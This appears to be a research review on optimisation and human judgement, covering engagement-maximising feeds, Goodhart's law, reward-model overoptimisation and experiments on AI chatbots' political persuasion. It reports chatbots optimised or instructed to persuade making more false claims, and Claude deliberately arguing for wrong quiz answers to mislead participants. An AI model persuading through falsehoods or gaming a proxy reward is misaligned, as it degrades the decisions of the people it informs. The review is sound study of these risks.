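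Another objection is that people check a belief less when being wrong has little effect on them. Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide action, from reflective ones, which people may hold just as confidently but seldom act on. For example, people who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 usually aren't afraid of the CIA, whereas someone who has seen their boss shredding documents is afraid to speak. Mercier concludes that reflective beliefs rarely harm their holders, but he admits that they can harm society. He says that public fear of nuclear power helped to close plants in Germany and Belgium, and that thousands died from the resulting coal pollution. He thinks this fear came mainly from intuition, not persuasion. But voters also have little personal reason to check a campaign's claims, because one vote hardly ever decides an election.

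*Book Review*, a critical post on the blog Traditions of Conflict, accepts that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Mercier's theory also leaves out some kinds of influence. When an interviewer suggested that slot machines exploit a bug in the human brain, Mercier agreed that they might manipulate people, but said that his book was about how people evaluate communication. Gamblers don't need to be persuaded to go to the casino. Much of what keeps people scrolling through a feed also makes no claim that they could check, so even excellent vigilance might not protect them from it.

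## The case that the objective matters more than the strength

Some people expect stronger optimisation to overwhelm human judgement, while others expect judgement to hold up. A third view is that the result depends mainly on what the optimiser measures. Optimisation helps people if they respond most to whatever serves their interests, and harms them if they respond most to something else. Stronger optimisation increases the help or harm.

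Suppose a hotel chain tests 100 versions of its booking page. If it keeps the version that earns the most per booking, that version may well include a pre-ticked charge for something worthless. If it keeps the version that leads to the fewest complaints, the charge will probably be removed. Testing 1,000 versions instead of 100 would then make the page more misleading if the chain chooses by revenue, and clearer if it chooses by complaints.

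### Time spent and value received

Suppose a company tests two feeds and chooses the one people spend more time on. A visit to feed A lasts 10 minutes, and each minute is worth +1 to the user compared with whatever else she would have done. A visit to feed B lasts 24 minutes. The first 4 are worth +1 each, and the other 20 are worth −0.3 each because by then she would rather be asleep. The company chooses feed B, even though a visit to it is worth −2 to the user (4 × 1 − 20 × 0.3) and a visit to feed A is worth +10. If the company could measure value, it would choose feed A from the same test.

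In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer an explanation for why someone might stay on a platform for 20 minutes that she would rather spend elsewhere. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The host means well in either case, and in their model the platform likewise wants only to make its users happy.

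The model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed in the first place, looking ahead to what the impulsive self is likely to do. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

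- v, the value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts
- q, the span of the content, which is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the moreishness of the content, which is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go on to the next
- W, the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Therefore

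average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the feed. The table gives examples with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
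| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.80 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

Longer-lasting interest and greater moreishness both lengthen the visit from 5 items to 9. Longer-lasting interest raises the visit's value to 18 and greater moreishness cuts it to 6, but a platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two changes. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point she quits, even though she had seemed more engaged than ever.

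Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + 0.8p. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to 11 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls as p increases further. The longest visits the user will accept last almost 19 items and are again worth nothing to her.

Maximising engagement can also serve people badly when weak self-control isn't the cause. A long series of instructional videos may hold someone's interest until she has learned what one short video would have taught her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content in their model isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. They also prove that maximising engagement serves users almost perfectly when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

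In the model, users have some protection because the reflective self can decide not to visit. Nobody who knew what feed B was like would open it. To keep well-informed users, its owner would have to cut the 20 bad minutes to about 13. A visit would then last 17 minutes, still longer than feed A's 10, but would be worth almost nothing to the user. Kamenica and Gentzkow's car buyers are in much the same position, since on average they gain nothing from visiting the dealer. The protection also depends on users predicting their own behaviour correctly and choosing when to start, which they don't do when they open a friend's message and find a video playing in it.

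### What a platform can learn from behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms also ask people after a visit how satisfied they are, and compare the answers with how long they stayed. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they want to spend and subtract that from how long they do spend. In the model, this difference equals p/(1 − p), the number of items that only the impulsive self wanted. Minimising the difference would be a poor goal, though, because people who never open the app have no unwanted time.

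A platform can sometimes infer from behaviour, without a survey, whether its content is moreish. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people come back, it has probably made the content more moreish. The platform can also insert a suggested break. People who are still interested will carry on afterwards, but those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave, so a high rate of departures suggests that the content is moreish. Autoplay removes a chance to leave, so if switching it on increases the viewing of celebrity gossip much more than that of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Each of these inferences depends on the designer having some idea of how the feature affects people, which can't be learned from the data alone.

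Users can also try to teach the algorithm what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to cover this. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but finds a favourite singer hard to switch off. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximises listening time will then recommend calm music only if she refuses the singer more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only people who look far enough ahead will find it worthwhile. Shirali shows that everyone else ends up serving the algorithm's objective. He also finds that adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead people need to look.

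### When a measure becomes a target

Visit length is a proxy for the value of a visit, and its failure is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) calls the general pattern proxy failure. It argues that selecting on an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal, but that the failure is often only partial. For example, pupils whose teachers teach to the test may still learn some mathematics.

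*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways in which proxies fail:

- The proxy and the goal are only loosely related. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets very tall players, but not the best ones.
- The relationship breaks down at extremes. An extra half-hour a day on a language app probably helps a learner, but an extra ten hours probably doesn't.
- Raising the proxy doesn't affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting on its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.
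- Someone games the proxy. If a feed ranks posts by how many replies they get, people can write posts that provoke an argument.

### Sound reasons and exploitation

Persuasion has a similar problem, because a message can win people over with good reasons or by exploiting a weakness. Suppose a message's persuasive force is the sum of R, the force of its sound reasons, and X, the force of its exploitation. Suppose also that R and X are independent across the candidate messages and each follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 for R and 1 for X. The campaign can measure only the total.

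If a message scores 5 above average, its expected R and X are proportional to their variances, which are the squares of the SDs:

expected R = 4/(4 + 1) × 5 = 4

expected X = 1/(4 + 1) × 5 = 1

A message that scores 10 above average has an expected R of 8 and an expected X of 2. Finding one takes much stronger optimisation than finding a message that scores 5 above average, because about 1 candidate in 80 scores at least 5 above average and only about 1 in 260,000 scores at least 10 above.

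Stronger selection therefore brings more good reasons and more exploitation, in the same ratio. The net result depends on how harmful exploitation is. Suppose each point of R improves people's decisions by 1 and each point of X worsens them by h. The net effect is then 4 − h for the message that scores 5 and 8 − 2h for the one that scores 10. If h is 1, stronger optimisation doubles the benefit from 3 to 6. If h is 6, it doubles the harm from 2 to 4. If h is 4, the effects cancel out however hard the campaign optimises. This is the third view in its purest form, since strength affects the size of the result but not whether it is good or bad.

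The ratio depends on the material available to the campaign. Adverts for a mediocre product may differ more in the tricks they use than in the reasons they give. If the standard deviations were 1 for R and 2 for X, a message that scored 5 would have expected values of 1 for R and 4 for X.

R's share of the score also depends on whether good reasons and exploitation tend to go together. With the original SDs, a formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) puts that share at (4 + c)/(5 + 2c), where c is the covariance of R and X, a measure of how they vary together. If better-reasoned messages tend to exploit less, with a correlation of −0.5, then c is −1 and reasons account for the whole score on average. With a correlation of +0.5, they account for about 71% of it.

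The ratio stays constant only because bell curves make extreme values very rare. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed quantities, such as wealth, than in quantities like height. Suppose that X follows the same bell curve as before, except that 1 message in 10,000 also uses a trick worth 10 extra points. Of the messages that score at least 5, fewer than 1 in 100 use the trick, and R averages about 4.6. Of those that score at least 10, about 93% use it, and R averages only about 1.9. In this example, stronger selection makes the winning messages less sound because far more of them use the trick.

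*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If X is heavy-tailed and R is much less so, then as selection strengthens without limit, the average R of the selected messages falls back to that of an unselected message, and exploitation accounts for the entire gain. If X has light enough tails and R has no upper limit, the average R keeps growing instead. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Meta used in training its ad writer, may not help, because with heavy-tailed errors a model can get a very high average reward for almost no penalty by occasionally producing an extreme reply.

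Even a good proxy could be unsafe if its errors are heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for one very heavy-tailed kind of error, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may become counterproductive once people use it to narrow the options to less than about the top half.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models of the kind developers use to train chatbots and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, but this is little evidence of how often an advertiser might find an unusually powerful trick. They also acknowledge that their results on selection assume that R and X are independent, which seems not to hold in practice. Still, the third view can't ignore strength altogether, because the mathematics shows that an objective can serve people well under mild optimisation and badly under extreme optimisation.

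### Whether commercial objectives serve customers

People who think optimisation outpaces judgement can accept all of this and still object that commercial objectives almost always diverge from users' interests. A better objective would help, but companies choose the profitable one. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics*, adds that competition requires measures that are quick and cheap to collect, and these measures leave out long-term results. A pension company can count this week's sales, but it may take 30 years to find out whether its customers can afford to retire. Braganza also argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors, which tends to make it less informative.

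*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) shows that profit can be a poor guide to whether customers benefit. In the model, a platform sells products of high or low quality, and customers learn the quality by using them. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. The platform can work out which products are glossy from data on similar customers, but customers don't realise that it knows.

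If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge makes customers better off. Customers soon see through a glossy product, so the platform does better by steering them towards good ones. If the gloss lasts, the platform pushes glossy products and customers end up worse off than if it had known nothing. The platform's profits rise in both cases. When the gloss lasts, offering more products makes customers worse off, because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

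The reply to the objection is that repeat business and reputation narrow the gap, because a company that depends on regulars has to please them. Rivals strengthen this pressure. In the first row of the table of feeds above, a visit is worth 10 to the user, so a platform with no rival can add up to 10 unwanted items before she stops coming. If a rival feed offers her a visit worth 6, the platform can add no more than 4 without losing her. This assumes that she can judge both feeds and switch freely, which is harder if all her friends use only one of them.

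*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models customers who choose sometimes on impulse and sometimes after thought. Even if a platform cares only about profit, its most profitable list may put products that are moderately good for both it and its customers at the top, ahead of those it would most like to sell. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, although some gained much more than others.

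Uğurel and Yabe propose changing the objective directly. Their system would recommend an outing only if the user is likely to enjoy it enough to justify the journey. Otherwise, it would recommend somewhere closer or nothing. But the system has to estimate that enjoyment, and the estimate is another proxy. Developers who train chatbots on users' approval face the same difficulty, because people may approve of a reply that doesn't help them.

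The argument from repeat custom therefore works for products that people buy often and can judge soon afterwards, but not for products like mortgages, whose faults people discover late or never. It is also weak for political campaigns, because a voter who regrets her choice has to wait years to vote again and may never learn that a claim was false.

### Where the views make different predictions

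The third view risks being impossible to disprove, because its supporters can always blame harm on a bad objective afterwards. A fair test would vary the objective and the strength of optimisation separately. The view would be wrong if changing the objective made little difference to how well people decided. It would also be doubtful if objectives that served people well under mild optimisation regularly harmed them under stronger optimisation.

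Few studies vary both, but five narrower questions help to separate the three views.

| Question | If optimisation outpaces judgement | If people are hard to manipulate | If the objective matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does influence keep rising with optimisation? | Yes, and exploitation supplies much of the gain | It soon levels off, unless the messages offer better reasons | It may, but this alone doesn't show harm |
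| Does accuracy fall as influence rises? | Usually | Seldom, because people reject claims that seem false | Yes if the optimiser measures only persuasion, but not if it also measures accuracy |
| Do the effects survive ordinary life? | Yes, even when people are busy and hear from rivals | Mostly not, because people ignore messages or hear the other side | It varies, and harm lasts longest where people discover mistakes late |
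| Do people endorse the result on reflection? | Often not | Usually | Yes if the measure follows their reflective preferences, but not if it follows their impulses |
| Can people adapt? | Too slowly | Yes, mainly by becoming more suspicious | To some extent, but changing the objective helps more |

If campaigns tested messages purely for persuasion and the winners were less accurate, this would count against the idea that people are hard to manipulate, but it would not show whether the strength of the testing or the choice of measure caused the drop in accuracy. To find out, researchers would have to test equally hard for messages that are both persuasive and accurate, and see whether the drop disappeared.

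## Does optimising political messages make them more persuasive and less accurate?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far of whether optimising political messages for persuasion makes them less accurate. Its three experiments covered 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers optimised some of the chatbots for persuasion, measured how much each one changed participants' views, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the chatbots made.

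Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all the set-ups. In a follow-up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

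### Selecting persuasive replies

To optimise the chatbots, the researchers collected 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and recorded how much each one changed the participant's mind. They used this data to train a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given the conversation so far. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted 12 replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot itself stayed the same. The method resembles an A/B test in which a model's predictions replace people's responses.

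The average gain from picking the best of several replies depends on three quantities:

gain per reply = m × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidate replies, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the replies' true persuasiveness, and m is the number of standard deviations by which the top score exceeds the average. If scores follow a bell curve, m is about 1.63 for the best of 12 replies, 1.87 for the best of 20 and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. Drafting 1,000 replies instead of 20 would therefore increase the gain by about 73%, while doubling ρ would double it.

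Selection worked best on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. On closed models from companies such as OpenAI, it added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that closed models write more uniform replies, which would make σ smaller and leave less to choose between. The table compares selection with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

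| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | +3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | +2.94 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | +1.59 |
| Reward model, closed models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| Personalisation | 8.5 | +0.43 |

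The figure for computing power is predicted from the trend across all the models. Larger models were more persuasive when they all had the same post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. But size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although both were probably the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

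Personalisation made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, even though it is one of the main reasons to fear them. The researchers gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method increased persuasion by more than 1 point.

Optimisation can also make a cheap model competitive. Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little computing power could optimise a model in the same way if it could first record people's reactions to thousands of conversations.

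Some kinds of optimisation made little or no measurable difference. The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which did not significantly change the models' persuasive effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse when 835 people in the United States read short texts on ten political issues. Training a small Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 SD, but further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03 SD. With about 167 readers in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest further gain, but it found no sign that persuasive effect rises steadily with each round of optimisation.

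### Why information persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues told the chatbot to use one of eight approaches in each conversation. Offering facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when they told the chatbot only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that basic instruction, as was "deep canvassing", in which a persuader draws out the other person's experiences.

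The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight approaches, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all the set-ups, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The most persuasive chatbots were those that offered the most apparent reasons, which is broadly what Mercier would expect.

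Information density explains much less of the reward model's success. On open models, the replies it selected contained only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would add about 0.35 points, roughly a seventh of the 2.32-point gain. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the increase in claims as further evidence that information drives persuasion, but the reward model probably also selected for something else, such as claims that answered the person's particular objections.

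### The cost to accuracy

A language model with access to web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach, but it often lowered the share of their claims that were accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The accuracy of GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Reward-model selection lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

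Of these comparisons, the one with the reward model gives the clearest evidence about optimisation, because the researchers changed only how the chatbot chose its replies. Accuracy fell slightly. It differed much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the newer one better at political persuasion, and any of its changes could have caused the errors. The evidence from the instruction to use facts falls between these two. The instruction did not come from training, but a campaign that tested the same eight instructions for persuasion alone would have kept it and the errors it caused.

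Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Among the open models with the same post-training, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on the most persuasive conversations made open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate, although it didn't make them more persuasive.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction, personalisation and training. This raised the average effect from 9.4 points to 15.9. In the preprint, 29.7% of the claims from this combination were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% for the average set-up. In the version Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, the 29.7% figure is 30.0%, and the effect on people who initially disagreed is 26.1 points instead of 26.5. The gains in the table above are the same in both versions.

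A larger share of false claims doesn't necessarily leave people worse informed. The most persuasive combination produced 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 for the average set-up. Participants therefore heard nearly 7 false claims instead of about 1, and nearly 16 true ones instead of about 5, though even the true claims supported only one side. Whether this left them better informed depends on which claims they believed and remembered. The researchers measured people's attitudes and how much they felt they had learned, which doesn't show how much they actually learned.

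### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The false claims might have helped persuade people, or they might have been a by-product, because a chatbot that makes many claims quickly may run short of accurate ones. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive than the same model told as usual to use facts. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the set-ups, inaccurate claims also didn't increase persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

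The fabrication test is fairly weak because the instruction led to only about one extra inaccurate claim in every 40, so it can't show what would happen if a chatbot invented most of its evidence. Still, the two results together suggest that falsehood more likely accompanied the gains as a by-product than caused them.

False claims can do harm even if they are only a by-product of optimising for persuasion. If they persuade people about as well as true claims, optimising for persuasion alone does nothing to discourage them. A developer who penalised false claims might lose little persuasiveness, as long as the chatbot had enough true claims to replace them. These experiments didn't test such a penalty, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage comes from the persuasion objective.

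### Chatbots against expert humans

Newer models persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in text conversations with strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The models in the three experiments on political attitudes included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all of them offered facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in 2025. The best performers in every expert group could win £1,000.

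| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The 4.1-point lead comes from the second experiment alone, and the AI's comparable lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

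The AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers assigned the limit at random. However, the limit changed the length of replies, their timing and the number of claims together, so we can't tell which mattered.

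Participants seldom noticed false claims. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. These results support the premise that people's limited attention gives fast senders an advantage, and they count against the view that people are hard to manipulate. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

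The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with a conversation about something else. Many donors may have been glad to give, so the extra 14.7p is evidence that the AI influenced people more, but not that they made worse decisions.

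Among people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The experiments compared AI with people, so they don't show how much of the AI's advantage came from optimisation.

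### Conflicting evidence about information

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that information is the general explanation. The researchers tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the American issues of a higher minimum wage and cheaper university tuition for illegal immigrants. On the tuition question, a conversation with a chatbot increased the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

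The researchers reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, which was to offer facts and evidence, but on average it made no difference to persuasion. With GPT-5 it cut the effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, and an earlier OpenAI model also became less persuasive. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3, a gain well within the margin of error. Campaigns therefore need to retest instructions when they change models, since one that relied on the 2025 finding with GPT-5 could have lost nearly half its persuasive effect.

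Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of named sources and numbers had almost no association with how far people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association, but a chatbot may suggest a petition only after someone has begun to agree. The result for sources is harder to dismiss. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier work, though, because a conversation can contain twenty factual claims without naming a source, and conversations with ten and thirty claims may get the same rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

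*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that information helps chatbots persuade. The researchers ran election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, and another experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Their chatbots persuaded people less when they were not allowed to use facts and evidence. Chen and colleagues reply that this ban may reduce persuasion simply by making a chatbot worse at conversation. About a third of the chatbots' persuasive effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so results might differ in real campaigns, where people may not know this.

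The chatbots that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that backed their opponents, even though the researchers had told all of them to be truthful, according to a commentary quoted in Nature Asia (2025). Both sides had the same task, so optimising for persuasion can't explain the difference. The commentary attributes it to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Some of the inaccuracy in political chatbots may therefore come from their original training, and telling them to be truthful won't necessarily remove it.

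### When persuasion improves belief

A persuasive chatbot can make people more accurate if it argues for the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz that paid people for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others had a partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade them. The partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

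| Partner | Correct when partner argued for the right answer | Correct when partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Depending on its goal, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points or lowered it by 15.1, which fits the view that the objective matters most. Claude had more influence than the human partners in both directions. A second experiment with DeepSeek v3 gave a similar result, with a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5.

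Claude's truthful arguments were more effective than its deceptive ones. People on their own got 29.8% of answers wrong. Truthful arguments corrected about 41% of those errors, while deceptive arguments caused errors on only about 22% of the answers people would otherwise have got right. This suggests that people evaluate what they hear, but not well enough to avoid losing money.

Participants also became more cautious as the quiz went on. Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point with each question, mainly because people followed its wrong advice less often. This was fairly easy to do in the quiz, because the researchers had warned participants that their partner might be unhelpful, and about half of the advice was wrong. People would have less chance to learn from a chatbot that misled them on one question in fifty. But the researchers also banned web searches, which would have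 exposed many of the false answers.

Conversations with chatbots can also weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in work reviewed by Liu and colleagues, found that talking to GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in theories about subjects ranging from the moon landings to vaccines. A later study with the same lead researcher, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that chatbots can also increase such belief. Evidence can therefore weaken even beliefs known for resisting it, but people who are willing to listen can also be misled.

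### From attitudes to decisions

The quiz comes closest to measuring decision quality, because participants wanted to earn money and a wrong answer earned them nothing. Political choices rarely have such a clear standard. If a chatbot raises someone's support for nuclear power from 40 to 55, she may have learned that it causes fewer deaths than she thought, or she may have believed an invented figure about its cost. Her rating changes by the same amount either way. To tell the two apart, researchers could correct the false claims, present the best case for the other side and check whether she still holds her new opinion.

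There is good evidence that some forms of optimisation make chatbots more persuasive, although the gains differ between models and some methods add nothing. The most persuasive set-ups in the largest study produced many more false claims, but selection by the reward model alone lowered the open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. It remains unclear whether people's knowledge got worse overall. The quiz shows that deceptive persuasion can make choices worse and truthful persuasion can make them better, but Liu and colleagues didn't vary how strongly they optimised the chatbot. The experiments therefore don't establish that stronger optimisation leads people to make worse political decisions.

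## How much political persuasion survives outside experiments?

In the experiments on political chatbots, researchers recruited people, gave them a topic and kept them talking about it for several minutes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion forces exposure on participants in this way. A real campaign first has to win people's attention, in competition with its rivals.

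### Campaigns before chatbots

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence about personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

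Campaign contact seemed to persuade voters in only two rare situations. In the first, campaigns faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

Some groups of people may respond to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. The campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find such groups, optimising its choice of audience rather than its message. According to a Kalla and Broockman briefing, using the results to decide whom to approach in one state won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

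There is less field evidence on television, with only one published test of candidates' television adverts among Kalla and Broockman's 40 experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political adverts and found small effects regardless of message, sender, audience or context.

Small effects can still decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote and a candidate loses by 4,000 votes. If better adverts had persuaded 3,000 of her opponent's voters (0.3% of all voters) to switch to her, the margin would have shifted by 6,000 votes and she would have won by 2,000.

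### What campaigns gain by testing adverts

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video adverts that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested on about 500,000 people. The testing company, Swayable, showed each person either a campaign advert or an unrelated public service video, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The researchers had the results of every such test, so campaigns couldn't leave out poor results. The effects below are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

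| Elections | Average effect | SD of true effects between adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On average, the standard deviation of adverts' effects is about half the size of the mean effect, so adverts 50% more or less persuasive than average are common. Campaigns can't easily tell in advance which adverts will be more persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues tested popular theories about tone, emotion, messengers and facts, and almost none predicted success consistently from one set of elections to another.

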